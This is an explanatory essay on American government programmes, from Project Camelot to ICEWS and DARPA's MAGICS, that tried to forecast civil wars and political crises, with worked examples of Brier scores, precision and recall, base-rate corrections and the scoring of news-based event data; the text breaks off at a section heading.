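# Government programmes to make social science predictive, and what they suggest for forecasting the effects of AI

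## The programmes, and how a forecast is scored

Since the 1960s, American defence and intelligence agencies have paid social scientists to forecast how people and governments abroad will behave, including where civil wars, coups, waves of protest and fighting between countries will occur. Two research agencies have sponsored much of this work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, called ARPA in its early years) funds high-risk research for the Department of Defense. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), founded in 2006, does the same for the intelligence agencies. Governments now want similar forecasts of how advanced artificial intelligence will affect work, security and politics, and the older programmes offer some sixty years of experience with funding such forecasts.

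### What the agencies wanted

The agencies wanted both warnings and advice on how to respond, as Project Camelot shows. The US Army funded the project through the Special Operations Research Office, a research group at American University in Washington. In December 1964 the office announced a study of whether a general model of societies could make it possible to "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing countries. *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot* (Horowitz, 1967) reprints the announcement. According to *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007), the planners had in mind an early warning system for revolutions, linked to a tested set of procedures for preventing them. They expected to spend four to six million dollars and 140 person-years on what they called a feasibility study, since nobody knew whether such a model was possible. The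 Secretary of Defense cancelled the project in July 1965, before the main work began, after a scandal in Chile.

Four decades later, DARPA wanted much the same thing from its Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), launched in 2007. Lockheed Martin (2007), announcing its contract, promised that commanders would be able to anticipate political crises worldwide and receive combinations of strategies for responding to them. *Exploring the Past, Anticipating the Future* (Schneider, Gleditsch and Carey, 2010) describes the brief as finding out which countries were heading for a crisis, what was driving the instability, and which mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic means would most likely ease it. Scientists at the Future Directions Workshop (2025) on causal prediction were still asking how to "model, predict, and guide" complex human systems.

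The US government had a wartime precedent for consulting social scientists. During the Second World War the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, hired anthropologists, economists and psychologists to judge enemy morale and help plan bombing, according to *Strengthening Ties Between the Two Communities*, part of a review by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. The Cold War made such advice seem urgent again. The leader of a Smithsonian Institution research group that advised the Pentagon around 1960 complained that American representatives had several times seemed to be "caught unaware by revolutions", with angry crowds around US bases where nobody had noticed any anger before. In January 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared support for wars of national liberation. Congress put about $120 million into research on limited war the same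 year.

In *The Best-Laid Schemes*, Deitchman (1976), a Pentagon official who helped to steer the social research, describes what happened next. A committee of physicists, engineers, generals and admirals toured countries receiving American military aid. They came back convinced that better weapons would not be enough, because the pressing questions were how a government could organise against guerrillas and improve relations with its own people. The chairman, a physicist, told the Secretary of Defense that the First World War had been the chemists' war and the Second the physicists', and that a third might well be the social scientists'.

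By 2010 the intelligence agencies had a more technical reason for such programmes. Many events that matter to national security have too little data for a statistical forecast, so the agencies must rely on human judgement. IARPA therefore issued its *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), a call for research on how to collect the judgements of more than a thousand scattered analysts and combine them into one probability.

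| Programme | Years | Sponsor | What it set out to predict | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Camelot | 1964–65 | US Army, Department of Defense | Internal war in developing countries | Case studies feeding a general model of societies |
| Crisis Management Program, with its Early Warning and Monitoring System | from 1974 | DARPA | Crises within and between countries, month by month | Indicators drawn from records of governments' actions |
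| State Failure Task Force, later Political Instability Task Force | from 1994 | CIA | Civil war, genocide, the collapse of regimes | Statistics on country data going back to 1955 |
| ICEWS | 2007–13 | DARPA, then the Office of Naval Research | Rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic and international crises | Statistical models and simulations, fed by news that software reads |
| Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) | 2010–15 | IARPA | Political, military and economic events, a month to a year or more ahead | Pooled judgements of many forecasters |
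| Open Source Indicators | early 2010s | IARPA | Civil unrest, disease outbreaks | Automated reading of news, blogs and web searches |
| Mercury | mid-2010s | IARPA | Events of similar kinds | Automated analysis of intercepted foreign communications |
| Ground Truth | late 2010s | DARPA | The behaviour of simulated societies | Research teams working out hidden rules |
| MAGICS | from 2025 | DARPA | Economies, population movements and other shifting human systems | New modelling methods, left to the applicants |

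Analysts used DARPA's first computerised warning system from a terminal connected by telephone line to a shared computer. They could look up what any government had done as far back as 1966 and read a monthly estimate of the probability of a crisis. *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System* (Davies and Bell, 1978) gives the operating instructions. ICEWS had a related purpose but far more data and money. Philip Schrodt, a political scientist who builds software that codes news reports, put its budget at $40 million for 2007 to 2011 in slides for his consultancy, Parus Analytics, and called it the largest quantitative project on conflict since the 1970s. The Office of Naval Research then kept it going through 2013, according to *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on Predictive Heuristics, a blog about conflict forecasting.

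Unlike the other programmes, Ground Truth did not forecast real events. DARPA wanted to know how accurate the methods of social science are, and whether the connections they find are causal or only correlations. Because nobody knows the correct answers for real societies, one set of teams built artificial societies with rules they kept secret, and other teams tried to model those societies, as DARPA describes in *GT*.

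### Explaining, predicting and prescribing

Explaining means finding what causes an outcome, predicting means saying what will happen, and prescribing means choosing an action that brings about a wanted result. These are separate tasks, but the programmes often included all three in one contract, as if skill at one carried over to the others.

Being able to explain an event, predict it or change it does not guarantee being able to do the other two. Suppose Tuesday's bus was late because a water main burst and closed a road. That explanation may be complete and correct, but it doesn't help predict whether Wednesday's bus will be late, because nobody knows when the next main will burst. A passenger can predict a late bus without knowing the cause. If the queue at the stop is unusually long at eight o'clock, the bus is probably running late, and this rule may work for years. But the queue is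 long because the bus is late, so sending people home from it would not make the bus come sooner. Painting a bus lane might improve the service over a year, even if nobody could ever say on which mornings it would help.

The gap between explaining and predicting bothered Ward, Metternich and colleagues, who built the ICEWS models. In *Stepping into the Future* (2012), they point out that their profession is very good at explaining a crisis once it is over. After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, commentators credited social media with the protesters' success. Ward and colleagues argue that if the dictators had won, the same commentators could have blamed the defeat on too much faith in social media and too little military force. An account that fits either outcome explains very little, and its writer never finds this out because nobody committed to a prediction before the event. Some public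 money still goes to understanding. The Minerva Research Initiative, which the US Secretary of Defense created in 2008, supports unclassified research to improve "basic understanding" of strategically important regions, a phrase the National Academies quote.

A model may forecast well using factors that nobody can change, which makes it less useful for deciding what to do. The standard example is rough terrain, which researchers on civil war often include in their statistics but no government can alter. Sean O'Brien, in the account of ICEWS that Schneider and colleagues introduce, advised forecasters who want to help policymakers to leave such factors out. That is sensible for a user who needs to choose an action, but terrain could still help a user who only wants to know where to keep an evacuation plan ready. Schneider and colleagues also report an objection to theories that claim iron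 laws. If states always act to maximise their power, a forecaster can predict that they will but has no advice to give.

IARPA tried to bring the two tasks closer through the conditional forecast, a forecast of an outcome if some stated event or policy occurs. One of its sample questions was whether a certain country would default on its debt in 2011, and another was what eurozone growth would be in 2012 if it did. A decision-maker can use the second sort of question more directly, but it has the same problem as the bus queue example. "If the queue is long, the bus will be late" can be a correct conditional forecast, but shortening the queue would not make the bus come sooner. Also, if the country does not default, nobody can score the growth forecast.

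### Scoring a single forecaster

Scoring a forecast requires a probability and an event that either happens or does not, as in "a 70% chance of a coup by 31 December". "A coup is likely" is too vague to score. The CIA's Sherman Kent tried to make such words more precise by tying them to ranges of probability.

The usual measure is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. Take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions:

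Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p the forecast probability and o the outcome, 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Some programmes add the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same version. The ACE call's metric, a "mean quadratic score", is the same idea.

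Suppose two forecasters, Hanna and Piet, answer five questions about one country. Piet is the bolder. The squared gaps stand in brackets.

| Question | What happened | Hanna | Piet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the president still be in office on 1 July? | Yes | 80% (0.04) | 95% (0.0025) |
| Will the army cross the border? | No | 20% (0.04) | 5% (0.0025) |
| Will the opposition boycott the election? | Yes | 80% (0.04) | 95% (0.0025) |
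| Will the general strike go ahead? | No | 80% (0.64) | 95% (0.9025) |
| Will the central bank devalue the currency? | No | 20% (0.04) | 5% (0.0025) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.16** | **0.1825** |

Hanna and Piet both favoured the correct outcome on four of the five questions, and Piet's forecast was closer on each of those four. He still has the worse score overall, because squaring the errors adds far more for a large error than it takes away for a small gain in confidence. On the strike question, Piet's penalty was 0.9025 and Hanna's was 0.64. Piet's 95% forecasts would have scored better than Hanna's steady 80% only if the outcomes he favoured happened more than seven times in eight.

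Hanna also happens to be well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the things she forecasts happen. She was 80% confident in each forecast and was right four times in five. Piet was 95% confident, so he should be right nineteen times in twenty. Five questions are far too few to tell whether he is overconfident or was unlucky once, which is why the larger forecasting programmes asked so many. ACE planned on about a hundred a year.

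However, a forecaster can be well calibrated just by using the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. Suppose coups strike two countries in a hundred each year. Someone who says 2% for every country, every year, will be almost perfectly calibrated and earn a Brier score of about 0.02, eight times better than Hanna's, without indicating which countries are more likely to have a coup. The score is low because the questions were easy. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions.

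IARPA built such a comparison into the ACE contracts. Government testers would recruit a separate group and average its forecasts, and each research team had to beat that average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. Where no second group exists, the simplest comparison is the no-change baseline, which forecasts that things will go on as they are. It is harder to beat than it sounds. In a country whose civil war lasts five years, a monthly no-change forecast is wrong only twice, when the war starts and when it stops, though those are the two months people most want to predict.

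### Scoring a warning system

Many of the crisis models give a yes-or-no warning, and for these "accuracy", the share of all forecasts that were correct, can mislead badly. Suppose a system covers 50 countries for 20 months, or 1,000 country-months, and 20 of those contain a crisis. The system gives 30 warnings, of which 15 are right. Its precision, the share of warnings that were right, is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Its recall, the share of crises that it warned of, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. With 15 false alarms and 5 missed crises, it is correct in 980 of the 1,000 country-months, an accuracy of 98%. A system that never gave a warning would miss all 20 crises and also have an accuracy of 98%.

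In 2007, Lockheed Martin announced a goal for ICEWS of forecasts with "greater than 80 percent accuracy". How ambitious that was depends on how often crises occurred in the countries concerned and on what counted as a correct call. Precision and recall are more informative, but improving one usually worsens the other. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more crises but also produces more false alarms. The user has to decide which error is worse. An embassy planning an evacuation can tolerate more false alarms than a general who has to move troops each time.

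These figures are of little use if the modeller computes them on the cases used to build the model, because a model with enough variables can fit any past, including its chance patterns. The remedy is an out-of-sample test, on cases that the modeller did not use. The ICEWS competitors built their models on data for the Pacific region from 1998 to 2004 and then produced eight quarterly forecasts for the next two years. O'Brien urged conflict researchers in general to test their models the same way and to stop relying on tests of statistical significance, which show that a pattern in the old data is unlikely to be chance but not whether it will help predict the next case.

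A model that passes a test on 2005 and 2006 may fail once the world no longer works as it did then. DARPA's Victoria Romero made this the central problem when she presented MAGICS, the agency's newest attempt, to prospective applicants. Romero (2025), in *Methodological Advancements for Generalizable Insights into Complex Systems*, said that progress had levelled off, that current statistical methods cannot produce models that stay valid when conditions change, and that social systems react to being observed. The winning teams would have at most twelve months to show something better.

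## Statistical models of political crises

In 1994, at the request of Vice President Al Gore, the CIA began paying a group of academics to work out which states were likely to fail. The group called itself the State Failure Task Force and later the Political Instability Task Force. It used public statistics going back to 1955 and eventually published its data and methods, so other researchers could check the work, correct it and test it against later events.

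### What counted as a crisis

Forecasting "state failure" requires deciding which events qualify. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) gives the rules that the task force settled on. A civil war counted if fighting that involved the state killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. An "adverse regime change" was usually a fall of six points or more within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. The collapse of central authority and the seizure of power by radical revolutionaries also counted. So did genocide and the mass killing of political opponents, even with fewer victims than in a civil war. Peaceful moves to democracy, like Spain's after Franco, did not count.

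Such events tend to come in clusters, so the task force treated events in one country as a single episode if they overlapped or came less than five years apart. It found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, 71 of which combined several kinds of event. The list is broader than the phrase "state failure" suggests. Besides Rwanda and Somalia, it includes France in June 1958, when de Gaulle returned to power, and the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982, during the conflict in Northern Ireland. The task force's charter ruled out including the United States, as the political scientist Gary King (2005) noted in *State Failure*.

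The data covered about 7,500 country-years, a country-year being one country in one calendar year. An episode began in only 1.9% of them.

### Three stable countries for every crisis

When events are this rare, most data collection goes on years in which nothing happened. The task force avoided this with the case-control method, which medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases by comparing patients with a sample of similar healthy people. For example, if a country in sub-Saharan Africa fell into crisis in 1969, the researchers randomly picked three others in the region that had been free of crisis from at least 1965 to 1971. They then compared all four countries as they were in 1967, two years before the crisis. They had to drop some episodes because the country was too new, or the crisis too early, for data from two years before. That left 117 onsets and 351 stable controls. The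 researchers drew the controls three times, and the results hardly changed.

To find what set the crisis countries apart, they used conditional logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression gives each factor a weight and adds the weighted factors up into a score for each country. The conditional version compares each crisis country only with its own three controls, so that differences between regions or periods cannot produce the result. If the four countries in a group have scores S₁ to S₄, the probability that the first is the one heading for a crisis is

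P = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂ + e^S₃ + e^S₄)

and the method chooses the weights that make the crises that really happened as probable as possible. Suppose one country belongs to the riskiest type of regime, which has a weight of 3.61, and the other three are full autocracies that are like it in every other way and so score 0. Since e^3.61 is about 37, the model gives the first country 37 chances in 40.

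The researchers tried a long list of factors from earlier studies, including income, ethnic diversity, inequality and oil exports. They expected to need a complicated model, with a different version for each kind of crisis, but a model with four variables did as well as any other they tried. The table gives the odds ratio for each variable, which is how many times higher the odds of a crisis are when the condition holds.

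| Condition | All crises | Civil wars | Regime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy (compared with full autocracy) | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 | 28.5 | 157.0 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.2 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* | 1.7* | 3.5* |
| High infant mortality (75th compared with 25th percentile) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries | 22.0 | 16.7 | 1.1* |
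| State discrimination against a minority | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.6* |

*Too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

Factionalism here means politics in which rival blocs refuse to compromise and the winner takes everything. Goldstone and colleagues give Thailand before the 2006 coup as an example. The ratio of 37 is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.5 to 101, and the ratio for neighbouring conflicts is based on only 11 crises.

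James Vreeland, another political scientist, objected to the factionalism result, pointing out that the people who code factionalism for the Polity scale take account of low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters. If so, the model might be predicting violence from violence that had already begun. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and civil violence to the model. If regime type had only been a proxy for unrest, its effect should then have shrunk, but it did not.

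The task force also compared its model with an influential one by James Fearon and David Laitin, which relied more on income, population and terrain. On the same cases, the task force's model identified 82% of the crises, and Fearon and Laitin's variables identified 71%. The comparison was a little unfair, since Fearon and Laitin had set out to explain civil wars, not to predict every kind of crisis two years ahead. But the task force's model also did better on civil wars alone, by 81% to 69%.

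### What "over 80%" meant

To turn scores into warnings, the researchers ranked the countries by score and chose a cut point above which the model predicted a crisis. They set it where the model was about equally accurate for crises and stable cases, correctly classifying 80.3% of the crises and 81.8% of the stable cases. The task force's claim of "over 80%" accuracy is the average of two such percentages, as Goldstone (2008) explains in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*. With data from four years before the crisis instead of two, accuracy fell only to about 75%.

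Goldstone and colleagues then gave the model a harder test. They imagined an analyst in 1994 who ranked every country in the world by its risk two years ahead, and who updated the weights each year using only data from earlier years. A country in the top fifth of the ranking counted as a warning. The results for 1995 to 2004 were:

| | Crisis began | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning (top fifth) | 18 | 233 |
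| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model correctly classified 18 of the 21 crises (86%) and 81% of the stable country-years. Fourteen of the crises were in the top tenth of the ranking.

However, only 18 of its 251 warnings were right, or 7%. One would expect this from the low base rate of crises. If 19 of 1,000 country-years come before a crisis, and a model is wrong about 20% of each group, it correctly flags about 15 of the 19 and wrongly flags about 196 of the other 981. Only 15 of its 211 warnings are then right, or 7%. The same error rates look far better in the matched sample, where a quarter of the cases are crises, because they give about 94 correct warnings and 70 false ones.

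The calculation assumes that the error rates from the matched sample hold for all countries, and the test on all countries shows that in this case they held quite well. They might not have, since the controls came from the same regions as the crises and the researchers had left out countries that were just recovering from trouble or about to fall into it.

The task force's model was 81% accurate, while never giving a warning would have been 98% accurate. But of the roughly 25 countries on the task force's list each year, about two went on to have a crisis, while a country off the list had about a 0.3% chance of one. The list would be useful to an official who can look closely at only some countries, but it would do very little to justify cutting off aid or moving troops. Some of the 233 false alarms may also have been cases where somebody saw the danger and acted to prevent a crisis, which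 the table does not record.

False alarms can be expensive for a government. *Rare Events* (2009), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, gives the example of earthquake prediction in China. Officials correctly predicted a large earthquake at Haicheng during the Cultural Revolution, but missed the one in 1976 that killed a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s, forecasters gave more than thirty well-publicised warnings, all wrong, and the evacuations and lost business cost so much that the government introduced penalties for inaccurate predictions. JASON suggested that one false alarm a month might be tolerable if it led only to a closer and cheaper look.

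### King and Zeng's correction

The task force had mishandled base rates long before. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) examined its reports from the 1990s and found that the probabilities were much too high. The case-control method deliberately uses a sample with a high share of crises, so it overstates risk unless researchers correct for this, and the task force had not. It had reported a 72% risk of failure for Brazil and 45% for Somalia. The corrected figures, which King later gave in his short account of the dispute, were 11% and 4%.

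The correction is simple to do with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In a sample with three stable cases for each crisis, the odds of a crisis are 1 to 3. In the world, at a rate of 1.9%, they are about 1 to 52. Every country's odds in the sample are therefore about 17 times too high. The factor is about 20 in King's figures, where the correction lowers Brazil's odds from 2.6 to 0.12 and Somalia's from 0.82 to 0.04.

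The mistake also distorted the threshold for issuing warnings. The task force had warned of failure whenever its reported probability was above 26%, which corresponded to a corrected probability of only 1.6%. The best threshold is 1 / (1 + C), where C is how many times as bad a missed crisis is as a false alarm, so warning at 1.6% makes sense only if a miss is about 60 times as bad. King and Zeng suspected that the task force had meant to use a ratio of 3. They objected that nobody had chosen the ratio of 60, though they did not say it was wrong and remarked that it might even be too low for people living in the countries at risk. They proposed a survey to find out what ratio policymakers had in mind.

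King and Zeng also judged that the task force had exaggerated its forecasting success and drawn unreliable conclusions about causes. But they called its data the best in existence, and they ranked the simple correction as improving the forecasts more than any of the more sophisticated techniques they added.

The task force accepted much of this criticism. Goldstone and colleagues kept the case-control design, which King and Zeng themselves recommended for rare events, but warned readers that the scores from the matched sample were not estimates of risk. To estimate real probabilities, they refitted the model without the matching and adjusted it to the true frequency of crises, using the method in King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). They also reported the results of the test on all countries, including the 233 false alarms. King and Zeng had improved the forecasts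 with neural networks, but when the task force tried these, it found them not substantially better than its simple model.

Still, results from the matched sample continued to make the model look more accurate than it was. In his 2008 report for policymakers, Goldstone said that roughly 90% of the countries in the highest tenth of risk had a crisis within two years. That figure comes from the matched sample. In the test on all countries, the top tenth contained about 125 country-years, of which 14 (11%) were followed by a crisis.

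### Why the accuracy did not last

In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the task force's model on different periods and found that its accuracy varied a good deal. It was highest in 1995 to 2004, the same years Goldstone and colleagues had used to check it, and relatively poor in more recent years.

Part of the reason may be how the model was tested. An analyst in 1994 could not have had this model, because the researchers chose its four variables and regime categories after looking at data up to 2003, although they calculated the weights using only earlier years. Just four of the 21 crises were entirely new to the researchers, and the model put three of those in the top fifth. That is a good result, but four cases are too few to settle much.

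The causes of crises also change. A model like this assumes that whatever made countries unstable in the past will continue to do so to the same degree. Suppose that in the 1990s ten in every hundred factional democracies fell into crisis, and one in every hundred autocracies, but by the 2010s the figure was four in a hundred for both. A model with the old weights will still rate factional democracies as the greater risk and, if the two types are equally common, will miss half the crises. The Arab uprisings look like a real case of this, because they broke out in autocracies, which the task force's model treats as the safest type of regime. But Bowlsby and colleagues found that the uprisings alone did not account for the decline in the model's accuracy. They found similar problems in other researchers' models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict.

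Refitting the model each year improves it only slowly, because the world produces two or three new crises a year and these have to outweigh more than a hundred old ones. Dropping the old cases would leave too few to estimate anything, since the task force counted only 17 new episodes from 1995 to 2003. The four variables also change little from year to year, so the model can identify fragile countries but can't predict the month in which a crisis will start. Goldstone explained that a fragile country may need a trigger, such as an assassination or a rigged election, and that nobody can predict the trigger. This limitation was one reason for interest in models that use daily news reports.

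The forecasts also gave governments no guidance on what to do. Goldstone and colleagues had hoped that they might help with this, since a country can sometimes reform its institutions, but they found that a reform that leaves an autocracy only partly democratic can make a crisis more likely. *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal, concluded that such models had so far helped to warn of crises but not to develop policies for dealing with them.

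### Leaks, and forecasts under seal

Many political scientists came to believe that machine learning, in which software finds complicated patterns on its own, would predict civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, checked four papers from leading political science journals that seemed to show this. All four had data leakage, which means that the models were built using information from the test cases.

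Researchers can easily leak test answers into the training data by accident. Suppose a researcher lacks infant mortality figures for some countries in some years, and has a program estimate them from the rest of the table, including whether a war broke out. If the researcher sets aside the test cases only afterwards, the estimates contain information about the test outcomes, which a flexible model can readily pick up. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. The margins of error were also wide because there were so few wars. In the task force's test, catching one more or one fewer crisis would have changed the share caught by five percentage points.

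JASON warned that even a clean set of test cases works only once, because a researcher who sees a poor result and improves the model has started to fit the model to those cases. Forecasting the real future avoids both problems. VIEWS, a research project that forecasts armed conflict around the world, has organised competitions of this kind. In the latest, funded by Germany's foreign ministry, entrants had to forecast how many people would die in fighting involving a state, in each country and each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They submitted their entries by the end of June 2024 and VIEWS then locked the forecasts, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries.

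In most countries nobody dies in such fighting from one month to the next, so the no-change baseline is exactly right there. Suppose a country has eleven months without a death and then 200 deaths in the twelfth. The no-change forecast is wrong once, by 200. A more cautious forecaster who predicts five deaths every month is off by 5 in each of the first eleven months and by 195 in the twelfth, a total error of 250. If the errors are squared before they are added, however, the cautious forecaster wins, by 38,300 to 40,000. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of scoring rule, which has nothing to do with understanding the country.

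An earlier VIEWS competition asked entrants to forecast the change in the number of deaths. The new one asked for a range of possible numbers for each month, with their likelihoods, an approach the organisers describe in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) as new to conflict forecasting. An entrant could then say that a country would most probably see no deaths but had a small chance of several hundred, which describes a fragile peace much better than a single forecast of five deaths. Both papers date from before the end of the forecast year, so they do not show whether any entry beat a no-change baseline. Until sealed forecasts beat that baseline by a clear margin, the wise assumption for 2025 and 2026 is that conflict models are better at ranking countries by risk than at predicting when the level of violence will change.

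### Events that have never happened

Civil wars are rare, but enough have happened for researchers to tell when a model is wrong. In 2009 the Pentagon asked JASON whether models could also anticipate events without precedent, such as a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon, and JASON answered that no credible method existed. Researchers validate a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, so they could not confirm a model of an unprecedented event before the event occurred, even if the model were correct.

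JASON rejected two arguments for relaxing this standard. The first was that the threat was too urgent to wait for proper tests. JASON called this misguided, since the threat would last a long time and fields of research make progress by testing small results and building on them. The second was that it was wrong to expect reliable prediction from social science, because so much of human behaviour is random. JASON replied that many models in the natural sciences also give only probabilities, and scientists still test them.

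JASON advised studying smaller events that happen often and are related to the rare one. Seismologists cannot predict a particular earthquake, but they know that quakes one point higher on the Richter scale are about ten times rarer, and engineers use such estimates in building codes. JASON tried the same approach on terrorism, using a published study of attacks from 1968 to 2006, of which about 9,100 had killed somebody. The number of deaths followed a fairly regular curve, with many small attacks and very few large ones. According to that curve, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York was 23% over the whole period. A decade has about 2,400 deadly attacks, roughly a quarter as many, so the chance for the following ten years was about 7%.

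JASON then criticised its own estimate. The frequency of attacks may change. The curve combines attacks made with different weapons, and it includes no data on kinds of attack that nobody has yet carried out, such as nuclear attacks, so the true risk could be much higher. Nobody can use the 7% figure to work out which group to watch or where. The whole method also assumes that large attacks have the same causes as small ones, which cannot be tested.

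JASON urged the Pentagon to ask its researchers narrower questions. For example, a researcher can find out whether fewer former prisoners return to violence when the government rewards the families of those who renounce it, but nobody can check an answer to "How can we end terrorism?"

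## Forecasting from news reports and online activity

Infant mortality and type of government change too slowly to show when a crisis will start, but the news changes every day. Researchers have been turning news reports into numbers for statistical models since the 1960s, and in the 2010s they added tweets, Facebook pages and other records of online activity.

### From a sentence to a number

The method goes back to Charles McClelland, a political scientist whose work DARPA funded. Schrodt (2013), in *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, dates the agency's support for this line of research to 1965–1980. Coders read news reports and recorded who had done what to whom, and when. DARPA's computerised warning system of the 1970s used these records, known as event data. Coding by hand was slow, and in the 1980s a project at the US National Security Council tried and failed to code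 the major newspapers in close to real time, as Schrodt recounts in another set of slides. In the 1990s, software replaced human coders.

A coding program uses two long lists, one of names and one of verb phrases. It looks for a listed verb phrase in a sentence, then for the names that go with it. For example, an invented report from Monday 5 March 2012 might read: "Ruritanian police arrested 40 opposition supporters on Monday, a day after the opposition threatened the government with a general strike." The program should produce two records, one for the arrests and one for the threat.

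| Date | Actor | Action | Target | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2012 | Ruritania, police | Arrest | Ruritania, opposition | Material conflict |
| 4 March 2012 | Ruritania, opposition | Threaten | Ruritania, government | Verbal conflict |

The record omits the number 40, so the arrest of 4,000 people would have produced an identical one. A crude program might also wrongly code the sentence "The central bank arrested the fall of the currency" as an arrest.

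The program then counts the records by country and month. If it finds 12 threats and demands from the opposition to the government in February and 31 in March, the forecasting model receives the numbers 12 and 31. ICEWS sorted its events into four broad kinds (verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict) and derived 130 monthly measures from them.

Ward and colleagues report informal checks in which human graders found that about half of the records produced by older software were right, compared with more than 70% of those produced by the ICEWS software. Human coders are right about 80% of the time at best. If errors are steady, a trend can still be visible. A program that missed a third of all threats every month would count 8 and 21 instead of 12 and 31, and the rise would still be obvious. Errors that come in bursts do more harm, for example when many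 newspapers report one clash and the program counts it many times.

### How ICEWS combined its models

By December 2008 the ICEWS teams had collected 6.5 million news stories from 75 sources, among them the Associated Press, *India Today* and the *Jakarta Post*. They added about a hundred other sources on economies, populations and leaders. In *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, the programme's manager, O'Brien (2008), called the combined data set the largest yet collected for forecasting instability. To keep the work manageable, the teams had the software code only the first four sentences of each story, where reporters usually put the main facts.

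Lockheed Martin's team fed this material into six models. A University of Washington model used the ties between countries, such as trade, the movement of people and social similarity. Researchers at Kansas and the College of William and Mary supplied three statistical models. Two agent-based models from the University of Pennsylvania simulated leaders and groups who follow set rules. Those two covered only six and four of the 29 countries, the ones the team thought hardest.

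The team combined the six models with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities estimated from past cases. Suppose that, in the past, a rebellion followed 60% of the time when the trade model and the news model both predicted one, 35% when only the news model did, and 10% when only the trade model did. The network can then turn each new pattern of predictions into a single probability. Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes, and these did. When one model missed a rebellion in 2005 or 2006, another predicted it, except in Bangladesh.

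Later versions took a weighted average of the models' forecasts. If a model with a weight of 0.7 forecasts an 80% chance of a rebellion, and another with a weight of 0.3 forecasts a 30% chance, the combined forecast is 65%.

### What the scores measured

For the test on 2005 and 2006, each team had to forecast six months ahead. DARPA counted a probability of two-thirds or more as a "yes" and one-third or less as a "no". Anything in between counted as no forecast, so a team could abstain on doubtful cases. To pass, a team needed accuracy above 80%, recall of 80% and precision of 70%. DARPA scored only each team's best three of the five kinds of crisis.

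Only Lockheed Martin's team passed. It met the targets for rebellion, insurgency and ethnic or religious violence, but not for domestic political crises or crises between states. When scored quarter by quarter, it met the targets for rebellion and insurgency and came close on ethnic violence.

Schrodt later repeated the exercise with GDELT, a much larger public collection of event data. For rebellion in 2005 and 2006, he got 91% accuracy, 87% precision and 67% recall. For conflict between countries, he got 92% accuracy, 65% precision and 66% recall.

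KDnuggets' *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest* (2011), an excerpt from a *Wired* article, gives much less favourable results from O'Brien's own published account. Of 16 rebellions, political upheavals and incidents of ethnic violence, the ICEWS models forecast the right quarter for four and the right year for nine.

The two sets of figures can both be true, because most crises last. Suppose that, of ten countries over the eight quarters of the test, eight had a rebellion throughout and two had one that started in the third quarter and continued to the end. That would make 76 quarters of rebellion. A forecaster who always predicted the situation of six months earlier would get 72 of them right, a recall of 95%, but would miss both outbreaks. In the records of the later, worldwide ICEWS, Nigeria had ethnic or religious violence in every month from 2001 to 2014, so a forecaster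 could have predicted the next month without a model.

The same caution applies to the later models by Ward and colleagues, which made monthly forecasts up to three months ahead. On data held back for testing, their Brier scores ranged from 0.03 for international crises to 0.08 for rebellion. Depending on the kind of crisis, the models gave a randomly chosen crisis month a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet month 92% to 98% of the time. The table of results doesn't include a no-change forecast, so it doesn't show how much better the models did than simply assuming that current conditions would continue, if they did better at all.

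Ward and colleagues also doubted their own test, since they had adjusted the models until they did well on the held-back data too. They therefore forecast insurgency for the first three months of 2011 and checked the forecasts against records that had not existed when they built the model. India and the Philippines ranked highest, and both had insurgencies, but Maoist guerrillas were already fighting in both countries. Nepal was a false alarm. The only miss was one event in Cambodia, which Ward and colleagues suspect was a border clash with Thailand that the software had misread.

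*Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data*, a study of 25 countries, concluded that its model's precision and recall were too low for practical use. The model was usually more than 90% accurate, but crises occurred in only 6% of the half-month periods, so a model that never gave a warning would have been 94% accurate.

### Egypt, and the handover

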